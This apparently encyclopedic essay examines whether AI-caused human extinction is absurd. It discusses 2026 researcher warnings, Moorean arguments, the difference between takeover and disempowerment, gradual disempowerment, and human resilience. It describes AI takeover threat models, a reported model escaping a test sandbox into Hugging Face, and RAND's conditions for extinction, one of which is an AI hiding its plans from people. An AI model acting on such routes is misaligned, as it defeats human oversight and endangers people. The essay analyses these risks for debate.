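# Human extinction or permanent loss of control: what the claim that AI doom is absurd is aimed at

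## The objection that AI extinction is too absurd to believe

People raise the implausibility objection when they reject an argument because its conclusion seems too unlikely to be true, without first saying which premise is false. They often raise it against the claim that artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Such warnings have circulated for years. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a notable example. In September 2026 a resignation at an AI company brought the claim to a mass audience, and people raised the objection within days.

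Jacob Coxon had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 8 September he left Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both statements. Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told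 the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed not unreasonable.

The replies were scornful. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, spoke of a "doom loop". The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric "deranged" in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Three weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

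Some critics also accused the companies of talking up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. This complaint is about motive, so a person can hold it and still think the danger is real or, like Ball, think the researchers are sincere but mistaken.

### The argument under attack

Coxon and Hubinger were posting on social media and did not write out a full argument. The reasoning behind such warnings usually has four premises:

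1. People build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Some of those systems pursue aims that no human intended.
3. Those systems take power, and no human group can take it back.
4. Having taken power, they cause the death of every human being.

If all four are true, everyone dies. The fourth premise is the killing step.

Most of what the two men wrote concerns the first three premises. Coxon predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that would "acquire real power and resources", a prediction quoted at length in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This prediction covers the premises about capability and taking power. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan for alignment supports the second premise. Neither post explains why AI systems that had already taken power would then kill everyone, and Marcus focused his reply on that gap.

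When CNN asked Coxon for the scenario that leads to extinction, he pointed to an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. The incident is some evidence that AI systems do things their makers did not want, but how much is in dispute. LeCun says the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, in badly designed sandboxes. Either way, the incident has no bearing on whether or how AI could kill everyone.

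A shorter form of the argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. This form is easier to remember, but "destroy" covers everything from the loss of human autonomy to the death of every human, so a reader who objects to the second premise may have either outcome in mind.

### Moore's hands

Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion has a respectable history in philosophy. Sceptics about the external world argue roughly that if you know you have hands, then you know you are not a disembodied soul deceived by an evil demon. They add that you do not know this, and conclude that you do not know you have hands. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore answered such arguments in a 1939 essay by holding up his hands and saying "Here is one hand, and here is another." On the usual reading, he accepts the sceptics' first premise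 but argues that because he knows he has hands, he also knows that no demon is deceiving him.

Moore argued the same way against David Hume. If Hume's principles were right, Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed, but he did know it, so the principles were false. Philosophers call this reversal a Moorean shift. The person making it must be surer that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true, but doesn't have to show where the opponent went wrong.

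Applied to AI, the shift looks like this:

- If premises 1 to 4 are all true, everyone dies.
- It is not the case that everyone will die.
- So at least one of premises 1 to 4 is false.

The logic is valid, and arguing this way can be reasonable. A student who sees an algebraic "proof" that 1 equals 2 is right to reject it before finding the step that divides by zero. Critics can reject Coxon's argument in the same way if they are justified in asserting the second line.

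Moore required the premise of his proof to be something he knew, and "not merely something which I believed". He could see his hand in front of him, but nobody can see the human population of 2036. Confidence in the second line therefore has to rest on something other than sight, and it matters what. It could rest on the belief that killing billions of scattered people is extremely hard, or on the belief that no AI system of the kind in premise 1 is coming.

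The second basis makes the reasoning circular, because a critic who expects humanity to survive on the grounds that superhuman AI is a fantasy cannot then use humanity's survival as evidence that it is one. The philosopher Crispin Wright brought a similar charge against Moore. He argued that seeing a hand justifies belief in the hand only for someone who already has reason to believe in an external world, so seeing the hand cannot supply that reason. James Pryor disagrees because he thinks perception justifies belief directly, but his defence doesn't apply here, since we can only forecast humanity's survival, not perceive it.

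Moore's method also works poorly on people who start from different convictions. Someone who finds the sceptic's premises more credible than the existence of Moore's hand should, by the same method, side with the sceptic. Hubinger, who works on alignment and thinks nobody has solved it for superintelligence, evidently does not start out nearly certain that humans will be here in ten years, so calling the conclusion absurd gives him no reason to change his mind.

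Suppose, though, that the critic is right and AI does not kill everyone. The shift then establishes that the chain breaks somewhere, and there are four places where it could break first:

| First premise to fail | What the world looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Nobody builds AI far more capable than humans |
| 2. Unintended aims | Such AI exists and does what people meant it to do |
| 3. Taking power | Some of it has aims of its own, but humans keep or regain control |
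| 4. The killing step | AI holds power, and at least some people live on under it |

Disbelief in extinction is equally consistent with all four rows. In the first three, the path to an AI takeover ends before AI gains power. In the last, AI does gain power, and someone who was right that the extinction argument was unsound would still live in a world run by AI systems. Disbelief alone doesn't show which row is true, so the critic has to address the premises.

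Some do, and they disagree with one another. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can, on their own, become superintelligent, which is a denial about capability for one family of systems. The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, grants the capability for the sake of argument. He holds that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value its continued existence. Newport's doubt, if he is right, removes the takeover along with the extinction. Franzen's thought about what a powerful AI would value does not by itself remove the takeover, because a ruler can value the people it rules. (He has a further argument, that humans could fight back with the help of other, friendly AI systems, and that one does bear on who ends up in charge.)

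### Feeling that something is absurd and thinking it improbable

People who call AI extinction "absurd" may be expressing a reaction or estimating its probability. Ryan Cooper's *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation* (2026) ran in *The American Prospect* under a line about "strange nerds distributing imaginary stories on the internet". This ridicule conveys Cooper's reaction, but a reader can't tell from it whether he puts the chance of extinction at 3% or at one in a billion. The headline's separate call for more evidence is reasonable.

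Estimates are more open to challenge. A reasoned low probability names an event and a period, gives grounds, and would shift if the grounds did. Hubinger's statement names an event and a period, putting the chance that every human dies within a decade above 10%, but it gives no grounds. Ball objects that the number seems "plucked out of thin air", and Hubinger's post contains no derivation. The post alone therefore should not change anyone's estimate very much, but the lack of support for 10% is not evidence for 0.1%, and a critic who puts the chance near zero should give a derivation too. In his second article, Ball says that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", meaning that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He may be right, but that does not change the probability of extinction.

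Hubinger's figure is also easier to agree with than the uproar suggests. Someone who thinks humanity will most likely survive the next ten years can accept it, because a chance just above 10% leaves a nearly 90% chance of survival. People who put the chance below 10% do disagree with him, but even a person who says 1%, a factor of ten lower, can compare reasons with him premise by premise, or multiply the chances of the separate steps and see where their results diverge. A person who merely laughs offers no estimate or reasons to compare.

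Whether AI extinction seems absurd also depends on things unrelated to the argument. Franzen cites a poll by Blue Rose Research, dated 9 September, in which 64% of roughly 2,300 respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. A Bloomberg journalist described the firm's chart as a year's worth of changing attitudes in one week. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has accused the firm of asking leading questions in its AI polling, so the 64% figure deserves some suspicion. But if opinion shifted even part of that distance, new reasoning was not the cause, since Ball and The Next Web both observe that Coxon's argument was an old one. Coxon's seniority and the argument's wide reach made it seem less silly. Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that such claims tap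 into "our very primal fears". Decades of films have also made the story familiar, which can make it gripping to some listeners and seem like fiction to others.

Even so, the reaction may have some value. People often know more than they can put into words, and a sense that something is off may reflect a good argument they haven't spelled out. Someone who finds extinction absurd may be responding to a real fact, such as how many people there are and how differently they live. To find out, the critic has to say exactly what they think could not happen.

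### Four outcomes that go by one name

People use "AI doom" for at least four things:

- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- An AI takeover happens when AI systems that no human group controls come to hold effectively all power.
- Disempowerment is the loss of meaningful human influence over the course of civilisation, whether or not people survive and prosper. It is permanent when they have no realistic way back.
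- An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through some lasting condition short of it.

An AI takeover would by definition disempower people, and so would human extinction, but either could happen without the other.

AI systems could come to run the banks, the power grids and the armies, defeat every attempt to remove them, and then leave people alone because people no longer threaten anything the systems want. Billions of people would survive such a takeover. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replies to a critic who raises a similar possibility, that AI systems might want power to some extent but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

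AI could cause human extinction without taking over only if people used it to do so. Suppose a small group orders an obedient AI system to design a pathogen and releases it, and the pathogen kills everyone, including the group. Humanity would be extinct even though premises 2 and 3 were false, since the AI had no aims of its own and never held power. Franzen similarly fears people who train AI systems and send them on destructive missions more than he fears the systems themselves, although he does not predict that such people would cause human extinction.

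The September warnings did not clearly separate these outcomes. Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and the words in parentheses could cover many outcomes short of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and added that "most people could die". That would not necessarily mean extinction, since about three billion people would remain if AI killed five billion. Semafor nevertheless reported his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

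The critics mostly answered the strongest wording. Marcus denied that AI would kill all humans, LeCun that it would wipe out humanity, and Franzen that it would kill us all. A reader can agree with all three and still be undecided about what Christiano said about control. So when someone calls AI doom absurd, it is unclear whether they cannot believe that everyone would die or that humans would lose control, which is supposed to happen first.

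## What it means for humans to lose power permanently

Losing control takes more explaining than extinction does, partly because AI systems could gain a great deal of power without humans losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates two meanings of "power" that people easily confuse. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the ability to get things done. If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you have lost something by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients gain power-to, since the patients have more years for their own plans.

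The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, the ability to achieve goals. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow directly that humans will lose power, because that conclusion uses "power" in a different sense.

Bales then distinguishes three things that people could lose:

- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
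- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, company and some purpose.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation.

Writers on AI takeover mostly use "disempowerment" to mean disenfranchisement, which fits the definition given earlier. Disenfranchisement doesn't require the other two. For example, a comfortable population with no say in where civilisation is going would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

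### How AI's gain could become humanity's loss

An AI system might want control over people because their labour is useful, or because they could switch it off or build a rival. Both motives depend on the system having middling ability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not control people, and a far stronger one would neither need their work nor be threatened by them. The zone may not exist, since a system able to subdue humanity might already be too capable to have a reason to do so. Even within the zone, a system would have reason to use force only if it worked better than trade. People would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, so a cautious system might prefer to trade.

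AI systems could also disempower people by taking resources. A system that takes land, energy and factories for its own projects can leave people with too little, even if they are neither useful nor a threat to it. How much it takes depends on its goal. A system whose goal is to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the world's power stations, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no end date, can always use more resources.

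Much therefore depends on whether AI systems will have goals of that second, open-ended kind. Bales considers this an unsettled empirical question. He finds the existing arguments speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But he accepts that if systems far more capable than humans did pursue such goals, the case for human disempowerment would be relatively strong.

His analysis covers AI systems that actively seize power. He mostly sets aside another way people could lose power, through the combined effects of many systems with modest goals.

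### Losing power without a disaster

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds irreversible collapse as a third endpoint, alongside extinction and permanent disempowerment. In such a collapse, people may survive but can never restore enough organisation and technology for a viable civilisation.

Humans could lose power permanently without a disaster to start it, and could stay healthy and rich throughout. People hand important decisions to AI systems and gradually lose influence, until they have no way to get it back. Each handover may be sensible. If an AI system plans a power grid better than the engineers do, the utility has good reason to let it, and other utilities have the same reason.

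A little probability shows why this matters for the implausibility objection. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E mean that at least one of the three endpoints comes about. Then:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has happened. Disempowerment without a catastrophe belongs to the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and Q at 90%. The first term is then 0.2%, but the second could be anything from zero to 98%. Evidence that humanity would recover from a catastrophe raises Q and has no direct effect on the second term.

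That doesn't make the second term large. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate it, and they hold that each step from delegation to permanent loss of control needs its own evidence. The spread of AI through offices and ministries is evidence only for the first step.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain how each step could lead to the next, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it cannot let too many of them starve or rebel. A company needs staff who turn up and customers with wages to spend. Nobody has ever seen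 a society without this dependence, so it is easy to underrate how much it protects people.

AI weakens institutions' dependence on people by doing the work instead. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI systems can undercut a firm that keeps them. An army that waits for a human to approve each move may lose to one that doesn't. Managers and generals who dislike the trend still have to follow it or be replaced by others who will.

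As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits can ignore its citizens more safely than one funded by taxes on their wages, much as some oil-rich governments can today. Something similar could happen to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes by a sympathetic critic, praises the paper's observation that cultures have always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A creed that told its followers to stop farming would die out with them, but it could spread if machines did the farming.

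Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think they might struggle even to sustain themselves.

People as a whole could lose their influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A sceptic who denies that AI systems will pursue unintended aims has therefore not ruled out gradual disempowerment.

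### Would people let it happen?

Rob Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, asked why ownership would not protect people, since humans who own the AI systems would receive the profits and end up richer than ever. Duvenaud thinks such protections are worth setting up, but he notes that owners have lost their position before. England's aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and most of the new wealth still went to others. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. In both cases, though, the people who gained were other humans, who could own factories and sit in parliament. For AI systems to gain in the same way, the law would have to let them hold property, or owners would have to stop directing what their property does.

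Ownership could also protect only a few people. If a handful of shareholders or officials directed all the AI systems, most people would have lost their power but humanity would not, because Bales's definition counts even a dictator's whims as human influence. This concentration of power seems at least as likely as a loss of power by everyone, since an institution that no longer needs workers or voters may still obey its owners. Competition may force owners to leave daily management to AI systems, because an owner who insists on understanding and approving every decision would lose to one who doesn't. But an owner can delegate all of that and still keep the right to replace the system.

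Honest AI advisers might help by warning people where things were heading, but a warning doesn't always change what people do. A government can know that an arms race will end badly and still continue because its rival does. It isn't clear whether better advice would make agreements between rivals easier or harder, because cleverer negotiators might find cleverer threats as well as deals that humans miss.

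In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe, with each loss of influence leading to another and no meaningful opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and people who resist because they feel pushed. Expectations can also change events, as when depositors who believe a bank will fail bring it down by withdrawing their money. People who believe that AI will take their power may likewise act long before it does. So the path could branch, reverse or change abruptly.

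Jedlička somewhat overstates the lack of opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider citizens using the state and culture to defend their economic position, and they give reasons why this might fail. But those reasons don't show that it would fail, and people would have the advantage early on, while institutions still need them and they can strike, vote governments out and refuse to serve. Gradual disempowerment can happen only if people don't use these powers in time.

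### Hard cases

The online essay *Levels of Doom* says that some people take "disempowerment" to imply extinction, while others imagine a good place to live. It distinguishes both extinction and disempowerment from "eutopia", a good future in which people keep the freedom and resources to become far more capable beings if they wish, with "no hard ceiling" on how much they can matter.

Suppose a benevolent AI governs a prosperous humanity. By the definition, people have lost power, however well they live. Even if the AI would step down when asked, it might also be able to refuse. Bales draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a ruler dominates people by being able to control them, even if the ruler never does so. Humans who depend on an AI's goodwill have influence only as long as it chooses to listen. This conclusion would change if the AI helped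 people grow until they could overrule it, which the essay's test for eutopia would allow.

Bales considers a case in which humans govern themselves on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He suggests this could happen if the AI systems cared a little about human autonomy, or if humans had weapons destructive enough that seizing Earth wasn't worth the risk. He calls humanity disenfranchised in this case, since it has no say over most of what civilisation becomes, but leaves open whether it is also disempowered. That depends on whose civilisation one means, because humans would still shape their own, and daily life might be as free as it is now. *Levels of Doom* gives a stricter answer, because the AI systems have limited what humans can become. Few people who call AI doom absurd are likely to have this outcome in mind, and some would not call it doom at all.

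A reserve in which AI systems keep some people alive is a clearer case of disempowerment. The inhabitants might eat well and choose their own friends, but the AI systems decide how large the reserve is, how many people live there and whether it continues. The self-governing Earth resembles a very large reserve, except that its people make their own rules and, in the version with weapons, can defend the boundary themselves.

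Voluntary delegation doesn't count as disempowerment if people can take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether humans still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to change the arrangement. A legal right to cancel is not enough. A hospital may be entitled to switch off the AI system that runs its wards, but it cannot realistically do so if it has no staff who can do the work. The skills needed for such work tend to disappear gradually, so people might lose the ability to take back control without noticing.

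An ordinary citizen today has one vote among millions and no influence over what AI companies build. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel disempowered and feel all right. They may reasonably ask what they would lose, and one answer is the protection that comes from being needed. A single worker hardly matters to a government, but workers as a group do, and each of them benefits from that. The definition of disempowerment used here doesn't capture everything this citizen cares about. If ten people used AI to rule the world, humanity would not count as disempowered, but the citizen would be much worse off.

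### What "permanent" adds

Past empires, dynasties and dictatorships have all ended, some after centuries in power. The claim that AI rule would never end is therefore extreme and needs more support than the claim that it would begin. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even if humans failed to regain power for a long time, that would not prove they never could. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent would have to explain why humans could not recover later.

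Permanent disempowerment is very unlikely if humans keep a small but steady chance of regaining power, so anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain why that chance would not last. Suppose, for illustration, that humans have lost power and have a 5% chance of regaining it in each decade. The chance that they are still without it is about 60% after a century (0.95^10) and about 0.6% after a thousand years.

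If the chance of recovery is 5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance that humans never recover is 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 and so on, or about 90%. The most important factor is therefore whether recovery keeps getting harder.

Humans might lose power permanently under AI rule. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, and many have fallen when those people stopped obeying. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence, and it would not return if machines that could maintain themselves replaced those people.

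## Why killing every human is hard

Machines that could maintain themselves would make it hard for people to win back power, but killing everyone would be a further, very large task. About 8.2 billion people live in almost every environment on land, and a disaster that spared a few thousand of them might not end the species. This resilience is probably the best argument for calling AI extinction absurd.

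Sienicki and Sienicki hold that anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence that the disaster would be terrible isn't enough. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed research on what could kill everyone. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans across the places they inhabit, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and outpace every attempt to respond. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several of the known threats together, though he is much less certain about AI and technologies that don't exist yet.

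### How many people would have to die

Percentages can make mass death look closer to extinction than it is. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about as many people as live in Germany.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
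| 99.99999% | 820 |

Each row leaves a tenth as many people as the row above. Getting from 8.2 billion to 820,000 takes four tenfold cuts, and getting from there to a single person takes almost six more. On this scale, an agent that has killed 99.99% of humanity is less than halfway to killing everyone.

Some forecasting questions count a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Even by that looser standard, fewer than about 6 in every 10 million of the world's 8.2 billion people could survive.

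No disaster in recorded history has come close to killing every human. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza at 1–5% of the world's population. He also cites an estimate that diseases carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which matches the first row of the table, but only for one part of the world. In one of the grimmer models he reviews, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills over five billion people, mostly through famine, which is still too few to reach the first row.

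Each further cut in the population is also likely to be harder than the one before, at least for a single method of killing. The survivors of the first few cuts would tend to be the people who were hardest to reach, best supplied or most careful, so a method that killed nine in ten of the general population might kill a much smaller share of them.

### Where the last people would be

About two million people live in the Sahara, according to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, who published the figure from a team in a 2022 forecasting tournament. If a catastrophe killed everyone outside the desert and no one in it, about 99.98% of people would die, but the survivors would still outnumber the population of many countries.

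The same team estimated that there are about ten thousand uncontacted indigenous people in the world. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) cites an estimate of over 100 largely uncontacted peoples. Many of them lack resistance to common diseases, so an infection could do them great harm, but it would be less likely to reach them. They also already know how to live without power stations or supermarkets.

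Islands offer similar protection. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, give the example of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, whose people are hostile to visitors and were apparently unaffected by the 2004 tsunami. If the rest of humanity disappeared, they might live much as before.

People can also isolate themselves once they know a disaster is coming. New Caledonia and American Samoa imposed quarantines during the 1918 influenza pandemic and had no deaths from it. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) proposes a way to rank island states by how well they could isolate themselves, so that some could prepare in advance.

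Different disasters also spare different places. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail, but Boyd and Wilson (2022) argue in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* that some island nations in the Southern Hemisphere might survive. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, which dimmed the sun across much of the world, provides a little historical evidence for this. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* reports that the effect was weaker on large islands than at continental sites at the same latitude, and that temperatures changed least in the south.

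Other people would have shelter because of where they live or what they do. By one count that Beckstead cites, Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with a million places to spare and several months of food. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than 100 and can stay underwater for over 90 days. But the food would run out, and submarine crews have historically been all male, which would make it hard to repopulate the planet.

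*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on threats including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. However, resilience here meant that a society could keep working and recover, which requires much more than some people staying alive. To cause extinction, one disaster would have to be lethal everywhere, or several would together have to leave nowhere survivable.

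### Surviving the aftermath

People who live through the first blow could still starve afterwards. Luisa Rodriguez, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation, asked how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to finish off humanity within about a generation. She looked at three cases:

- If half of humanity died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed, she thought extinction exceedingly unlikely.
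- If 90% died, with major damage to infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter, she thought it very unlikely.
- If 99.99% died, with extensive damage and a temporary change in the climate, she still thought it fairly unlikely.

Survivors would inherit food and tools meant for many more people. In the mildest case, Rodriguez expects these to last one to ten years, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers. Humans also lived without industry for hundreds of thousands of years, in very different climates.

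Some of her evidence, however, suggests that a few hundred people who know how to live in a place may have better prospects than many thousands who don't. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did.

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the number of separate groups that survivors would form. If each group has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all n groups die out is qⁿ. She considers eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, where each group has a 99% chance of dying out. Even then, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000 (0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003).

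The chance of extinction depends heavily on how many groups there are. The 820,000 survivors in the table could form 820 groups of 1,000. If each group again had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 3,800. If they formed 82 groups of 10,000, it would rise to 44%. With only 8,200 survivors in eight groups of about 1,000, it would be 92%. Larger groups should have a better chance of surviving, so using 99% for every group overstates the risk to the groups of 10,000. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

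She describes her work as a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the section about surviving the first years, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. She also worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and stay too small to last. Her estimates cover only about a generation, so they leave out slower dangers. *Population after a catastrophe* raises the possibility that hundreds of millions of survivors might begin to rebuild industry and still go into long-term demographic decline.

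The formula also assumes that the groups' misfortunes are independent. A drought in one valley doesn't kill people on another continent, but a permanent change to the atmosphere could harm every group at once, and so could an enemy looking for them.

### How few people could start again

Biologists call the smallest group with good long-term prospects a minimum viable population. *Extinction in population dynamics* gives a widely accepted definition: the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite foreseeable fluctuations. Because nobody can test this on people, several estimates for humans come from research on starships, where a closed crew would have to live and reproduce for many generations.

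Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage to the nearest known planet outside the solar system. A starting crew of 98 was enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. With 25 couples and a complete ban on inbreeding, about half of the voyages failed.

The figure of 98 depends on very close management. The simulation adjusted births every year to the number of people on board, restricted inbreeding and gave the ship room for 500. When Marin and Beluffi instead fixed births at an average of two per woman, within a narrow range of ages, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Survivors on Earth would have no computer to choose their partners, but they also wouldn't have to limit births to fit a ship.

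Other researchers give larger numbers. According to *HERITAGE* (2017), an earlier study using the same simulation, the anthropologist John Moore recommended 150 to 180 people for a 200-year voyage. Another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, thought a crew of 150 would always be close to extinction if a large disaster struck, and proposed 14,000. *World ships* (2020) compares seven such estimates.

Marin said in Euronews' *How many humans would it take keep our species alive* (2018) that 98 survivors of a global catastrophe could carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild the population. Smith objected that a genetic minimum "doesn't deal with real-world concerns". They were partly answering different questions, because a group can have enough genetic diversity to avoid serious inbreeding and still lose most of its adults in one bad winter.

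Some populations grew from very few people. Beckstead quotes a claim that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. Rodriguez notes that about ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though the descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases. These founders did not start on a damaged planet, so the examples are better evidence of what is genetically possible than of what survivors of a catastrophe could manage.

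The estimates run from about 100 to 14,000, so the threshold of 5,000 used in some forecasts falls inside the range. A world of 4,000 people might die out or recover.

### RAND's attempt to find a way

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tested the resilience argument directly. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

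The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of society as extinction.

They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** They do not think an AI could cause extinction this way, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. There are too few weapons to target everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the resulting ash would fall short of what the dinosaurs faced.
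- **Disease.** They considered extinction plausible but could not establish it. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for an AI would be communities that isolated themselves.
- **Changing the climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move as far as the poles. Deliberate heating on a much greater scale could leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

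The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the RAND report as treating deliberate changes to the climate as a true extinction threat, and so a potential falsification of the hypothesis. Of RAND's three tests, one did not refute the resilience argument, another was inconclusive, and the last may have refuted it.

Vermeer thinks an AI would need to meet four requirements to cause human extinction, and would fail if it missed any of them. It would have to intend to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support. The last is necessary because the AI would still have survivors to deal with after society had begun to collapse.

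These are demanding conditions, and Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without meaning to. He calls it "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone.

That conclusion is about what is possible, and the study doesn't estimate how likely it is. The study also covers only three kinds of threat, so its finding on nuclear weapons can't rule out threats from technologies nobody has invented. And the conditions don't apply equally to every AI. A system that people could still switch off would have to hide its plans, but one that had already defeated every government would have much less reason to.

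### Why bother with remote people?

RAND left motive aside, but forecasters had already considered it in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where teams wrote down why they thought catastrophes were likely or unlikely. The extinction question set the threshold at a population below 5,000, and one team described the difficulty of reducing the population that far as perhaps the most common argument against extinction.

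Several teams thought an AI would have little reason to kill the last survivors. One compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AI would not exterminate because they pose little or no threat. Another thought that even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw materials. An AI trying to avoid being turned off would have no reason to fear the villagers either.

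Teams also expected people to fight back. An AI trying to kill everyone would first need factories, mines and computer chips, and while acquiring them it would face the armed forces of several nuclear powers, including some forces at sea. Another team noted that AI could also help defenders, for example by making it easier to develop countermeasures to a disease, although mass-producing them would take time.

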